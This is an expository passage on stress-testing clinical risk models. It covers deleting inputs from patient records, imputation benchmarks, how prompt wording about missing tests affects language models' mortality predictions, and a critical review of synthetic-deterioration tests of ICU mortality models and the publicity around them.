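Tests on real changes in measurement are rarer. In *DeepJoint*, Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues (2022) used laboratory results from 30,834 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III to compare weekday admissions with weekend admissions, when staff may order tests differently. Their network learned to predict patients' survival as well as which tests staff would order next, when, and with what results. They report that it was more robust to the change than the alternatives. But weekend patients probably also differ from weekday patients in why they were admitted, so the comparison mixes a missingness shift with a case-mix shift. Isolating the effect of missing inputs requires keeping the patients the same and removing values deliberately.

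## Designing and running tests with missing inputs

A missing-input test measures how a finished model's predictions change when a tester deletes values from patients' records. The tester scores the same patients with and without the deleted values. The test has five steps:

1. Freeze the model and everything that prepares its inputs, including the imputation equations, default values, scaling constants and alert threshold. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTFT*, did this when they applied a model that forecasts vital signs and laboratory results to other databases. They filled the remaining gaps with medians from the training data and treated any variable that a database lacked as missing.
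2. Choose a realistic cause, such as a detached probe or a broken analyser. The cause determines which values disappear together, for how long and in which patients.
3. Delete those values from the raw record, before the software fills any gaps. If the software has already carried a reading forward, copies of it remain in later hours. Inputs calculated from a deleted value need recalculating too. The shock index, for example, is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure, so it cannot outlive either of them.
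4. Run the whole pipeline again and score the same patients.
5. Compare each patient's two scores, then the two sets of performance measures.

The pairing in the last step makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose 130 of 1,000 test patients die, and the model warns about 80 of them with full records but only 70 after the deletion. Sensitivity falls by 7.7 percentage points. If the two figures came from separate groups of patients, the 95% confidence interval for the fall would run from about −4 to +20 points, which includes zero. When both figures come from the same patients, the tester can count how many warnings changed. If 16 of the patients who died lost their warning and 6 gained one, the interval narrows to about 1 to 15 points. The count also shows that the deletion changed the warnings for 22 of these patients, although the net loss was 10.

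### Choosing which values to delete

| Test | What the tester deletes | Real event it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | Single values, each with the same probability | Isolated recording failures |
| Loss of a whole variable | Every value of one input, in every patient | A hospital that does not measure it |
| Disconnected sensor | All readings from one device for some hours | A probe that slips off a finger |
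| Absent laboratory panel | All results that come from the same blood sample or analyser | A broken analyser, or triage outside a hospital |
| Shortened observation window | Everything recorded after a cut-off time | A prediction that staff need early |
| Severity-dependent deletion | Values chosen according to their size or the patient's condition | A nurse who does not count a comfortable patient's breaths |

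Deleting values at random is the simplest test to program, but it is often too easy for the model. If a tester deletes 30% of hourly heart rates at random, the chance of losing any particular four consecutive readings is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. The last available reading before a deleted one is on average only 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.4 hours older. Heart rate changes little in that time. Poette, Mouysset and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking imputation strategies for missing time-series data in critical care*, found a correlation of at least 0.8 between heart rates up to three hours apart. Carrying the last reading forward therefore recovers most of the deleted information.

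Measurements go missing together more often in real data than when values are deleted at random. Poette and colleagues examined four vital signs in 26,167 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and found that about 16% of the gaps affected all four at once, probably because staff had suspended monitoring during a procedure. Deleting 30% of the values at random would remove all four in only about 1% of the hours with a gap.

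Poette and colleagues then deleted values in three ways and tested several methods of filling the gaps. When they carried the last reading forward, the average error was 0.52 standard deviations after random deletion and between 0.51 and 0.56 when all four vital signs were missing for one to three hours. When a single sensor failed for four hours, the error averaged 0.58 across the four sensors. They conclude that random deletion underestimates the error, but these figures only modestly support that. The error depended more on which sensor failed, at 0.39 for heart rate and 0.65 for breathing rate.

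Their more worrying result is that the methods filled in extreme values poorly. For mean blood pressure below 65 mmHg, the typical error (root mean square) was 15.2 mmHg even with SAITS, a neural network that was among the most accurate methods. Such low readings made up only 1.4% of the deleted blood pressures, so they hardly affect the average error. Errors in filled-in values do not directly measure the harm to a risk score, but a model that receives a near-normal pressure for a patient in shock is unlikely to score that patient correctly.

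Random deletion can also favour the wrong method. Giesa, Zhumagambetov and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking imputation methods on real-world clinical time series with simulated spatio-temporal missingness*, copied the structure of real gaps with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. With five vital signs, each present or missing, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible states. The researchers counted how often each state followed each other state in three hospital databases and generated artificial gaps with the same frequencies. Systolic and diastolic pressure, for example, always went missing together. Among 20 imputation methods, neural networks did best when the gaps had no structure, but simple linear interpolation did best when the gaps were realistic. (Linear interpolation draws a line to the next reading, so it suits retrospective research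 better than a live alarm, which has no next reading yet.)

### An early test with 23,813 input combinations

Early in the covid-19 pandemic, Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning with robustness to missing data*, tested a network on an unusually large number of random combinations of available inputs. The network predicted the result of a covid-19 swab test from 27 laboratory results and a score from a chest X-ray. They trained it on 640 patients at one Dutch hospital and tested it on 488 at another. For each number of available inputs from 1 to 28, they drew 1,000 random combinations, or used every combination if there were fewer than 1,000, for a total of 23,813.

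The network's AUROC averaged 0.857 over the 28 possible numbers of inputs. Its robustness to missing inputs came largely from training. The software hid each input with 60% probability, and the network learned both to predict the swab result and to reconstruct the hidden values. On heavily masked validation data, the network trained this way had an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.763 for the same design trained without hidden inputs.

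Even this many random combinations do not cover the most likely failures well. Five of the inputs are counts of different white blood cells, and at the test hospital each was missing for 14 patients, as expected if a single analysis produces all five. Random combinations usually delete some of these counts and keep others. The total white-cell count, which is roughly the sum of the five, was also an input, so a network could often infer a deleted count from the remaining ones. A broken analyser would remove all six counts, so the network could not do this.

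### Deletion that depends on severity

Because testers have the original values, they can make deletion depend on how abnormal each value was. Nobody can study this dependence directly in naturally incomplete records. If the software fills gaps with a normal breathing rate, deleting normal rates barely changes any score, but deleting the same number of high rates could turn many risks like the 35% in the earlier example into 10%.

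Both directions are plausible. Staff may skip measurements in patients who look well, but *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data* notes that critically ill patients may be unable to undergo some tests. Giesa and colleagues included a version of this deletion by raising the missing share in one band of values from 11% to 60%. They had to assume how missingness depends on the value. Real records rarely show what that relationship is, so it makes sense to run the test in both directions and report the worse result.

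Another weakness is harder to remove, because testers can delete only values that were recorded. *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring* notes that its simulated gaps all lay in stretches of complete data and may under-represent the situations in which readings really go missing. Requiring complete data can also change which patients are included. When Giesa and colleagues kept only stretches with all five vital signs, the number of patients from HIRID, a Swiss intensive-care database, fell from 36,098 to 11,286, and the share who died in hospital rose from 6.8% to 10.0%. It is usually better to start with ordinary records, including their existing gaps, and delete more values from them.

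### Masked observations and shorter windows in heart failure

Li, Zhou and Li (2026) tested a frozen model in this way in *Feature-token clinical transformer for 24-h landmark mortality risk stratification*. The model is a transformer, a neural network that weighs every input against the others. It makes one prediction, after 24 hours, of the risk that an intensive-care patient with heart failure will die in hospital, and it receives an indicator for each missing input. Li and colleagues trained it on MIMIC-IV and ran the stress tests on 9,837 eICU patients, 1,319 of whom died.

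| Inputs | AUROC | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 24 hours | 0.804 | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| 15% of observations masked | 0.790 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| First 12 hours only | 0.775 | 0.099 | 0.045 |
| First 6 hours only | 0.762 | 0.104 | 0.046 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 for death and 0 for survival. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, calculated here over ten equal groups of patients. Lower values are better for both measures.

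Masking 15% of observations lowered AUROC by 0.014 and barely affected calibration. The 95% confidence intervals for AUROC, 0.788–0.820 with full inputs and 0.770–0.810 with masking, overlap considerably. A paired interval for the difference would be more informative. The paper gives one for its comparison with XGBoost, a conventional decision-tree model.

The shorter windows reduced performance more. With six hours of data, AUROC was 0.042 lower and the average calibration gap was one percentage point wider. Predicting the overall death rate of 13.4% for every patient would give a Brier score of 0.116. The model improved on that score by 0.025 with 24 hours of data and by 0.012 with six, so the shorter window removed about half of that improvement.

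The model was already miscalibrated with the full window. Its average predicted risk was 11.3%, while 13.4% of patients died, and its predictions were too high in the riskiest group. The small changes in calibration error after deletions therefore mean that the model remained about as miscalibrated as before.

Cutting the window short also changes what totals mean, so it tests more than missing data. One of the model's inputs is urine output over the first 24 hours, which has a median of 1,160 ml in eICU. At a steady rate, a typical patient would have produced about 290 ml after six hours. If the software gave the frozen model that figure as a daily total, it would suggest kidney failure. A tester should treat such totals as the hospital's software would, whether or not that means rescaling them.

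The test also doesn't show how well the model would work in a hospital at hour six. Li and colleagues excluded stays shorter than 24 hours, which removed everyone who died or left intensive care on the first day. Staff making predictions at hour six couldn't exclude these patients, because they wouldn't yet know who would die or leave before hour 24.

### Removing whole variables

In *Mind the Missing*, Kwon, Yoon and Lee (2025) removed entire variables from the test set only. Their model, VITAL, predicts sepsis from the PhysioNet 2019 records. It converts each series of vital signs into inputs for GPT-2, an early language model, and inserts the word "Missing" wherever a reading is absent. It represents laboratory tests that nobody ordered with a learned "not measured" code.

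The test removed the most useful variables first, as ranked by a separate decision-tree model. The vital signs were all in the top fifth, so removing 20% of the variables removed every vital sign. Another version removed only laboratory variables.

| Share of variables removed | AUROC, vital signs and laboratory tests removed | AUROC, only laboratory tests removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.893 | 0.893 |
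| 10% | 0.878 | 0.876 |
| 20% | 0.846 | 0.866 |
| 30% | 0.827 | 0.867 |
| 40% | 0.813 | 0.860 |
| 50% | 0.806 | 0.859 |

Removing half the laboratory tests lowered performance by 0.034, compared with 0.047 for removing the top fifth of all variables. Kwon and colleagues regard the laboratory version as more realistic because vital signs are rarely missing altogether. It is also a milder test than the share of variables removed would imply, because about 95% of laboratory values were already missing from these records. Removing a laboratory variable therefore deletes few recorded results, whereas removing heart rate deletes a reading from most hours. A report of such a test should state how many recorded values were removed as well as how many variables.

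Models with similar scores on full data performed very differently once variables were removed. SeFT, which treats a record as an unordered set of measurements, had an AUROC of 0.812 on full data, and a standard transformer had 0.807. With half the variables removed, SeFT fell to 0.560, hardly better than chance, and the transformer fell to 0.749. VITAL stayed ahead of most competitors throughout, but with 40% of variables removed, an older model, Raindrop, was slightly better (0.818 against 0.813). That difference means little because the AUROCs varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs.

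### Removal at test time and retraining

Instead of testing a frozen model without a variable, researchers often train a new model that never had it. Retraining measures how much useful information the variable adds to the others. Removal at test time measures what happens to a hospital's existing model when the variable disappears. Comparing the two separates unavoidable losses from faults in the model:

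Total loss = (full-input model − retrained model) + (retrained model − frozen model)

Each bracketed term is a difference in performance, such as AUROC, on the same patients. The first is roughly the performance lost from having less information. The second is the additional loss from how the frozen model handles the missing inputs, which a better model could avoid.

Çallı and colleagues tested networks on seven cheap inputs that a clinic with few resources could obtain, both by removing the other inputs at test time and by retraining on the seven. One competing network had an AUROC of 0.893 without retraining and 0.912 with it, so the way it handled missing inputs lowered its AUROC by 0.019. Their own network did slightly better without retraining (0.919) than with it (0.912), so a clinic using it would gain nothing from a retrained version. The full-input AUROC of 0.924 is not a fair baseline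 for either pair of results, because it comes from 488 patients, and only 474 of them had all seven inputs.

*MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) mostly tests models retrained on incomplete data, rather than models facing a sudden failure. It compared six models on nine datasets of physiological signals and hospital records. One condition removed whole channels, such as a lead of an electrocardiogram (ECG) or one of the four data streams in MIMIC-IV. The other cut continuous gaps into channels that otherwise kept working. Each condition removed about 20% or 50% of the data. The study applied the same kind of deletion to the training, validation and test sets, so every model had learned from incomplete data before it was tested.

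Losing whole channels lowered AUROC more than gaps did in seven of the nine datasets. The difference was large in MIMIC-IV, where the 50% setting lowered AUROC across the three model families by 0.041 to 0.072 for whole channels and by 0.011 to 0.014 for gaps. This is plausible, since readings remain on either side of a gap but none remain from a lost channel. A generative model that reconstructed missing parts of an ECG raised AUROC by up to 0.038 when leads had gaps, but lowered it by 0.006 to 0.028 when whole leads were missing. It worked on each lead separately, so it had no data from which to reconstruct an absent one.

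One smaller experiment comes closer to a frozen-model test. Zheng and colleagues trained three models on one ECG dataset, fitted only a final layer to complete records from a second dataset, and deleted half the leads only at test time. AUROC fell by 0.033, 0.014 and 0.070. When they trained the same designs on the second dataset with leads already missing, AUROC fell by 0.014, 0.006 and 0.046. Missing leads thus appear to reduce AUROC more when the training data were complete, though the comparison is imperfect because the training data also differed in other ways.

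*Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden, 2026) compared sets of inputs for emergency patients ("MCI" stands for mass-casualty incident). The full set included early laboratory results, age and the presenting complaint, while the reduced set had only vital signs and simple bedside observations. Performance fell only modestly with the reduced set, which is encouraging for anyone designing a model for use at a disaster scene. A hospital whose laboratory system has just failed needs a different test, because its existing model may depend heavily on laboratory results that a model designed without them would not need.

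### Matching the test to the handling planned for use

Step four of the procedure runs the hospital's own pipeline because a tester who substitutes a better imputation method will get a misleading answer. For example, if the hospital's software fills in a normal value for the woman whose breathing rate nobody recorded, her predicted risk is 10%. A tester who estimated her breathing rate by regression would get a predicted risk of 23% and count a warning that the software would never send.

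Tsvetanova and colleagues measured how often such mismatches distort a validation. They simulated patients with two inputs and an outcome that occurred in 20% of them. One input was missing in 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. The development and validation datasets each had 100,000 patients. The researchers varied the inputs and the reasons for missingness to create 600 scenarios, and ran each one 100 times. They compared complete-case analysis (dropping patients with missing values), mean imputation, regression imputation, multiple imputation with and without the outcome, and pattern submodels.

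For each plan for using the model, they asked how far a validation with each method missed the performance that the model would have in use. The answer depended on whether the plan allowed gaps:

- **Every input required.** Multiple imputation that included the outcome gave unbiased estimates, provided that missingness did not depend on the missing value itself. If it did, every method was biased, and only a validation on complete data was reliable.
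- **Gaps allowed.** The validation generally had to use the same method as the planned software. Using multiple imputation to validate a model that will run with mean imputation gave biased results, although published studies often combine the two.

Multiple imputation that uses the outcome is designed to recover the results that complete data would have given. This is the wrong target for a model that will have to make predictions with missing inputs.

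The rule that validation should use the planned method for handling missing data is partly true by definition. Tsvetanova and colleagues defined bias as the difference from a validation that used the planned method, so a matching validation has zero bias. Their simulation also showed that other methods usually introduced bias, and that the bias depended mainly on the method used in validation and much less on the one used to develop the model. A hospital testing someone else's model should therefore handle missing data the way it plans to in practice, even if the developers used a different method.

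The researchers repeated the comparison with 6,600 patients who had lung surgery in Manchester or Liverpool, 204 of whom died within 90 days. The model had 12 inputs, and the one most often missing, a measure of how well the lungs transfer gas, was absent for 1,208 patients. The researchers developed models on 100 random resamples of the data and evaluated each on the original patients, using different methods to handle missing values. Regression imputation and multiple imputation gave similar results here, so swapping one for the other did little harm. Validating with mean imputation, complete cases or submodels gave quite different results from either.

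This real example may understate the problem, because the registry had removed every variable with more than 20% of its values missing before the researchers received the data. Both analyses used only regression models. For software that must accept missing inputs, Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend regression imputation or pattern submodels, which are easy to apply to new patients. QRISK's developers used multiple imputation, but the model replaces missing values with averages when in use. In cases like this, Tsvetanova and colleagues would ideally want two models, one for patients with complete data and one for the rest.

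### Telling a language model what is missing

When the model is a general-purpose language model, the wording of the prompt is part of the preprocessing, so it also has to be frozen in the first step of the procedure. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Mind the data gap*, tested how much the wording matters. They gave ten language models the laboratory results of hospital patients as text and asked for the probability of a stay longer than seven days, death in hospital, or readmission within 30 days. The models had no training on these tasks. The main experiment used 29 laboratory tests from 5,000 patients in MIMIC-IV.

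The researchers changed only how the prompt described the existing gaps, without removing any more data. The basic version left out tests that nobody had done. A second version listed them as not measured, a third included an instruction to consider why measurements might be missing, and a fourth did both. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, inferred from one patient's missing lactate test that doctors did not suspect severe sepsis. A logistic regression trained on the same patients did better with missingness indicators, so the gaps contained useful information.

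The language models did not use information about missing inputs consistently. GPT-OSS 20B improved on long stays with all three additions but got worse on deaths. When Qwen 3 14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was told to consider missingness, its calibration error rose on all three tasks, with an increase of more than 50%. Listing the missing tests and adding the instruction changed Qwen 3 14B's predictions of death in hospital by over 16% and GPT-OSS 20B's by over 11%, although the patients' data were identical each time.

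Kobayashi and colleagues also pooled the ten models in a regression. Positive coefficients in the table mean the prompt change helped, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level. The coefficients are too large to be in the original units of AUROC or calibration error, so their signs are more informative than their sizes.

| Task | Instruction: calibration | Instruction: AUROC | Listing missing tests: calibration | Listing missing tests: AUROC |
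|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | −0.56* | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Stay over seven days | −0.15 | +0.19 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Readmission | −0.35 | −0.50* | −0.07 | −0.32 |

The harm to calibration for predicting death in hospital is the best supported of these results, because it recurred with almost the same coefficient (−0.57) in patients from Columbia University's hospital, whose private records could not have been in the models' training data. Kobayashi and colleagues also suggest that larger models benefit more from an instruction about missing data, but the evidence for this is weak. None of the effects of model size was statistically significant, and in MIMIC-IV the coefficient for size with the instruction was negative for AUROC on all three tasks. The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well respond differently.

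The instruction also made some models fail to answer in the required format. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave no usable probability of readmission for 189 of the 5,000 patients with the basic prompt and for 764 with the instruction. The researchers compared performance only on patients for whom every model gave a probability, so these failures do not appear in the AUROC or calibration results. In a hospital, these patients would have no risk score, so a missing-input test should count such failures.

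## Testing a model on patients whose condition suddenly worsens

A model can have every input it needs and still miss a patient who is getting worse. To test how the model responds to such a change, an evaluator takes one patient's real record, moves one or more measurements into a dangerous range and checks how much the predicted risk rises.

Pias and colleagues published an extensive test of this kind in March 2025. Most of it used models trained on either MIMIC-III or eICU to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of data. The rest used models that predict five-year survival in patients with breast or lung cancer. The hospital models score each stay only once, so they are not deterioration alarms, but they should still give a high risk to a patient who has breathed five times a minute for two days.

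### Building sicker versions of healthy patients

The seed records for the vital-sign tests came from five MIMIC-III patients who survived. Their average readings lay in the ideal range, and their readings varied no more than is typical in the dataset. To test one vital sign, Pias and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Find the lowest and highest values of the vital sign in the dataset.
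2. Choose a value in that range, such as a breathing rate of 5.
3. Generate 48 hourly readings that vary randomly around it.
4. Put these readings into the seed record and leave every other input unchanged.
5. Score the new record, then repeat with a value one unit higher.

They also varied pairs of vital signs, such as breathing rate and heart rate. A third set of cases had six abnormal vital signs at once: systolic and diastolic blood pressure, glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature. Other cases covered the combinations of the three Glasgow Coma Scale subscores, which rate eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6. An automatic search also produced records in which the patient's condition worsens over the 48 hours.

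| Change to the seed record | Test cases |
|---|---|
| One vital sign | 7,075 |
| Two vital signs | 42,500 |
| Six vital signs | 126,950 |
| Coma-scale subscores | 970 |
| Gradual worsening, found by gradient ascent | 12 |
| Total | 177,507 |

The total number of cases overstates how much the study covers. Over 176,000 of them are variations on five patients, so an unusual value in one patient's original record, such as weight, could affect a fifth of these variations. Most cases also contain no sudden change. For example, a breathing rate of 5 throughout represents a patient who is persistently very ill. Only the 12 cases from the automatic search show a patient who starts healthy and becomes dangerously ill.

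Changing one input and leaving the rest alone can also produce impossible patients. Systolic pressure is the highest arterial pressure during each heartbeat, and diastolic pressure is the lowest. If a tester lowers the systolic pressure to 60 mmHg and leaves the diastolic at 75 mmHg, the highest pressure is below the lowest. Mean arterial pressure, another input to these models, would still be normal. A low risk score might then reflect the two normal pressures more than a failure to respond to the abnormal one.

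### Worsening a record by gradient ascent

The automatic search used a method called gradient ascent, which changes a record in small steps:

x_new = x + η∇L(x)

Here x is the patient's record, L is the model's prediction error (its loss), and the gradient ∇L(x) lists how fast the error grows as each value in the record increases. The step size η sets how far each value moves. Pias and colleagues calculated the gradient with the LSTM, the smaller of their two recurrent networks. They started from three more survivors and ran the search on single vital signs and on several at once.

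Because the seed patients survived, the correct answer at the start is "survival". For a predicted risk of death p, the usual loss is then:

L = −ln(1 − p)

This loss grows only when p grows. Each step therefore moves the record in whatever direction most steeply raises the LSTM's own predicted risk.

In the logistic regression used earlier for the woman with the unrecorded breathing rate, the risk was 10% at 16 breaths a minute, and each extra breath added 0.1 to the log-odds. The gradient is 0.1 × p, which is positive, so the search raises her breathing rate. The risk reaches the alert threshold of 0.22 at about 25 breaths a minute. If the model gave breathing rate a weight of zero, the gradient would be zero and the search would never change her breathing rate. Gradient ascent therefore finds only deteriorations that change a model's predicted risk.

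The search produced three records with falling systolic pressure, three with rising breathing rate and three with falling temperature. In another three, oxygen saturation, temperature and diastolic pressure worsened together. The vital signs were in the dangerous range for roughly the last third to half of each record. Two doctors reviewed the 12 cases and agreed that all should get a high predicted risk. For nearly all the other cases, the researchers inferred the expected answer from published normal ranges, which is a weaker basis than the doctors' review.

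### How unusual the test cases are

Pias and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far their cases were from the training data. This is the average distance values must move to turn one distribution into another. For two samples of one variable that are the same size, it is the average difference between values when both samples are sorted and paired in order. If three patients have heart rates of 70, 80 and 90 and three others have 100, 110 and 150, the differences are 30, 30 and 60, so the distance is 40.

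The mean distance of inputs from the MIMIC-III training data was 33.4 for the cases with several abnormal vital signs and 12.4 for the ordinary test set. The researchers conclude that ordinary testing covers a narrow range of conditions. They accept that such a large distance makes poor performance "somewhat expected", but consider such performance unacceptable in a hospital because real patients could have these conditions.

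The comparison supports the first conclusion, although the numbers are hard to interpret. Unless the researchers rescaled the inputs, a one-degree difference in temperature counts the same as a 1 mg/dL difference in glucose, even though the glucose difference is medically trivial. The baseline of 12.4 is also surprisingly high. Heart rates in two random groups of several thousand patients should differ by less than one beat per minute on this measure, so a few inputs with large values or recording errors may dominate the mean. Because the calculation treats each input separately, it also cannot detect impossible combinations, such as a systolic pressure below the diastolic.

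### What the hospital models recognized

The main comparison was between three models trained on MIMIC-III. Logistic regression uses summaries of each vital sign. The LSTM processes all the inputs together, hour by hour. The channel-wise LSTM processes each variable separately before combining them, and has about 20 times as many parameters as the LSTM. A critical case counted as detected if the model's risk score reached the alert threshold.

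| Model | One abnormal vital sign | Several abnormal vital signs | Worsening over 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

None of the three models responded to a dangerously slow breathing rate. The channel-wise LSTM gave rapid breathing an average risk of only 0.05 and a body temperature below 34 °C a risk of 0.01 to 0.08. Its predictions hardly changed with glucose or oxygen saturation. The LSTM responded much more to rapid breathing and low temperature, and it was the only model to give a higher risk at both ends of the systolic pressure range. It missed low oxygen, fever, and abnormal glucose and diastolic pressure. Logistic regression responded to low oxygen, but for each vital sign it responded to at most one end of the range.

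When several vital signs were abnormal, the models' ranking reversed, and the channel-wise LSTM went from worst to best. Pias and colleagues suggest that several abnormal readings give a network more information than one does. The LSTM's scores are consistent with this explanation, because when only one vital sign was abnormal, many scores rose slightly but stayed well below the threshold.

The researchers also checked whether the score rose at all when six vital signs moved into the dangerously high range. It rose in over 90% of cases for the channel-wise LSTM and in two thirds for the LSTM, but fell in every case for logistic regression. Evaluators should report both results because they reveal different faults. If a score rises only from 0.01 to 0.05, a lower threshold might make it useful, but no threshold can fix a score that falls as the patient gets sicker.

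These percentages depend on how the testers spread their cases over the possible values, so they do not estimate how many deteriorating patients a hospital would miss. For example, if values are tested in steps of one unit, glucose has hundreds of possible values and body temperature perhaps a dozen or two, so an average over all cases would mostly describe glucose.

Results from real patients offer a rough comparison. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, reproduced the benchmark's channel-wise LSTM and obtained an AUROC of 0.861 on MIMIC-III. The model identified only 25.5% of the patients who died in MIMIC-III and 18.6% of those who died at Stanford. Their threshold was probably well above 0.22, since only about 2% of the MIMIC-III survivors set off a warning. These results still show that a model of this design can have a good AUROC and miss many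 deaths among real patients.

### Inconsistent answers on the coma scale

Coma-scale totals from 3 to 8 indicate a severe injury, 9 to 12 a moderate one, and 13 to 15 a mild one or none. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk near zero for 15 severe cases. It also predicted a risk of 0.01 for a patient with a moderate total who opened their eyes and spoke normally but had the lowest movement score. When the movement score improved from 1 to 3, the predicted risk rose to 0.58.

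The LSTM made similar errors. It predicted a much better chance of survival for a patient with normal speech but the lowest scores for eye opening and movement than for one who scored a point higher on both. Logistic regression did best here. It gave every severe case a risk of at least 0.3, and its predictions changed smoothly with the scores.

A likely reason is that many of these combinations are very rare. Few people speak normally while neither opening their eyes nor moving, so the networks had little or no data to learn the risk from. Logistic regression adds up a contribution from each subscore, which it can estimate from patients with more common combinations. Its predictions are sensible as long as each subscore affects risk in roughly the same way regardless of the others.

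### Transformers and decision trees

Pias and colleagues also tested a transformer, a larger network with about 294,000 trainable parameters. It was more responsive than the LSTM to rapid breathing, high systolic pressure and low temperature. But it missed slow breathing and high temperature, reacted only weakly to low systolic pressure, and did not react to rapid breathing until the rate was very abnormal. When the transformer was trained on eICU, its predictions fluctuated considerably from one value to the next.

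Among models built from decision trees, a random forest responded well to most vital signs in both databases, though not to rapid breathing. XGBoost and AdaBoost hardly responded. The paper's discussion describes all three as unresponsive, which does not match its results for the random forest. Tree-based models cannot distinguish between values beyond their most extreme split, so if the highest split on breathing rate in any tree is 30, the model gives the same risk at 31 as at 60.

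### What the 66% headline describes

According to the paper's abstract, the models of death in hospital "fail to recognize 66% of the injuries" in the synthesized cases, but the main text does not show how this figure was calculated. The six vital-sign percentages in the table above average 36.5%, so the models missed an average of 63.5%. They missed 67.4% of cases with one abnormal vital sign and 56% of the worsening cases. None of these is 66%. The main text uses "injury" only for the coma-scale cases and gives no overall percentage for them, so the 66% may describe those cases or an average that includes them.

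Publicity for the study went beyond what it tested. Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) announced that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if the current models were in use. Axios's *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) reported that the models recognized an average of 34% of patient injuries, and added that about 65% of US hospitals use AI-assisted predictive models. But the researchers trained the tested models themselves, using public data and designs common in the medical literature. The study did not test any hospital's system or measure how often real patients resemble its cases.

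### Why the LSTM did best on the worsening cases

The LSTM detected 8 of the 12 worsening cases, twice as many as either of the other models. This is weak evidence that the LSTM is better at detecting deterioration, because the search used its gradient to create the cases.

The LSTM's average risk score on these records was 0.22 for falling systolic pressure, 0.23 for falling temperature and 0.23 for three worsening vital signs. The one case of rapid breathing that it recognized scored 0.22. All of these scores are at or just above the alert threshold. The main text describes a search that moves a record progressively closer to the LSTM's decision boundary, and leaves the full algorithm to a supplement. The scores suggest that the search stopped at about the point where the LSTM started to issue alerts. If so, its eight detections largely result from how the test records were made, and its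 four misses may only mean that the search stopped just short of the threshold for those records.

The other two models did not have this advantage. In the breathing-rate example, the search would stop at about 25 breaths a minute, where the first model predicts a 22% risk. A second model that gave breathing rate half the weight would predict 15% for the same patient and fail the test. It might still give a warning at 35 breaths a minute, but the search would never produce that case.

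Pias and colleagues report that the models recognized 44% of the worsening cases and 36.5% of the cases with steadily abnormal vital signs, and conclude that the models are slightly better at recognizing a worsening trend. The 44% is 16 detections in 36 attempts, 12 for each model. The apparent advantage disappears without the LSTM, because the other models recognized 33% of the worsening cases (8 of 24) and 34% of the steady ones. The samples are also tiny. The LSTM detected 8 of the 12 worsening cases, which come from only three patients. Even if the cases were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate between 35% and 90%.

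Pias and colleagues also use the search to identify the LSTM's most important inputs. When the search could change several vital signs, oxygen saturation and temperature fell sharply, and they infer that the LSTM relies heavily on both. Their other results conflict with this for oxygen saturation, which ranked only 15th in their analysis of input importance, and the LSTM barely responded when they changed it alone. The different step sizes they used for different vital signs, from 0.001 to 0.2, may partly explain the conflict, because an input with a large step can change a lot even if the model gives it little weight.

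To search for missed deteriorations, the tester could start with a record that doctors consider dangerous and change it to lower the predicted risk, while keeping the vital signs in the dangerous range. Any record whose predicted risk fell below the alert threshold would be a real failure, and the search would tend towards inputs that the model ignores.

A model can be tested on the records of patients who really deteriorated. Harutyunyan and colleagues plotted the hourly predictions of their best deterioration model for 100 random patients who died in intensive care. For many patients, the predicted risk was high days before death, but for many others it rose only in the last few hours. For a few, it was still low in the final hour, although the model's AUROC was 0.91.

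### Why the models responded so little

The training data contain few extreme values. Pias and colleagues found that most vital signs cluster around the middle of their range, and that each vital sign had a similar average and spread in patients who died and in survivors. The benchmark's preparation probably made extreme values even rarer. Harutyunyan and colleagues removed extreme outliers and excluded stays shorter than 48 hours, so the data omit patients who deteriorated and died on the first day. Their software also fills early gaps with normal values. Training minimizes the average error, and the few patients with extreme values contribute almost nothing to that average.

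The models can also rank most patients by risk without relying much on vital signs. In *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018), a random forest that used only the Glasgow Coma Scale predicted death in intensive care with an AUROC above 0.77. The tests of vital signs started with healthy patients and did not change their coma scale scores. The resulting records described alert patients with one or more alarming readings, so a model that relies on the coma scale might still predict a low risk.

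For logistic regression there is also a mathematical reason. The benchmark version summarizes each vital sign with six statistics over seven time windows. If a tester raises a steady series of readings by Δ, the minimum, maximum and mean in every window rise by Δ too, while the standard deviation, the skewness and the number of measurements stay about the same. That makes 3 × 7 = 21 inputs that move together:

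Change in log-odds = Δ × (sum of the 21 weights)

The log-odds change linearly with temperature, so the predicted risk can rise at one end of the range only if it falls at the other. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk for a patient at 37 °C, and its weights for temperature add up to −0.3 per °C. At 33 °C the log-odds are 1.2 higher and the predicted risk is 27%. At 41 °C, a life-threatening fever, the log-odds are 1.2 lower and the predicted risk is 3%, less than at a normal temperature.

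In the actual model, 13 of the 17 variables had negative weights, and temperature's was among the most strongly negative. This helps explain why the predicted risk fell when six vital signs rose together. The weights are probably not the whole explanation, because negative weights should raise the predicted risk when vital signs fall, yet logistic regression also did worst on those cases. The straight line results from the choice of inputs. If developers added the distance from a normal value as an input, logistic regression could produce a U-shaped curve. Harutyunyan and colleagues expected more elaborate inputs to improve their linear models.

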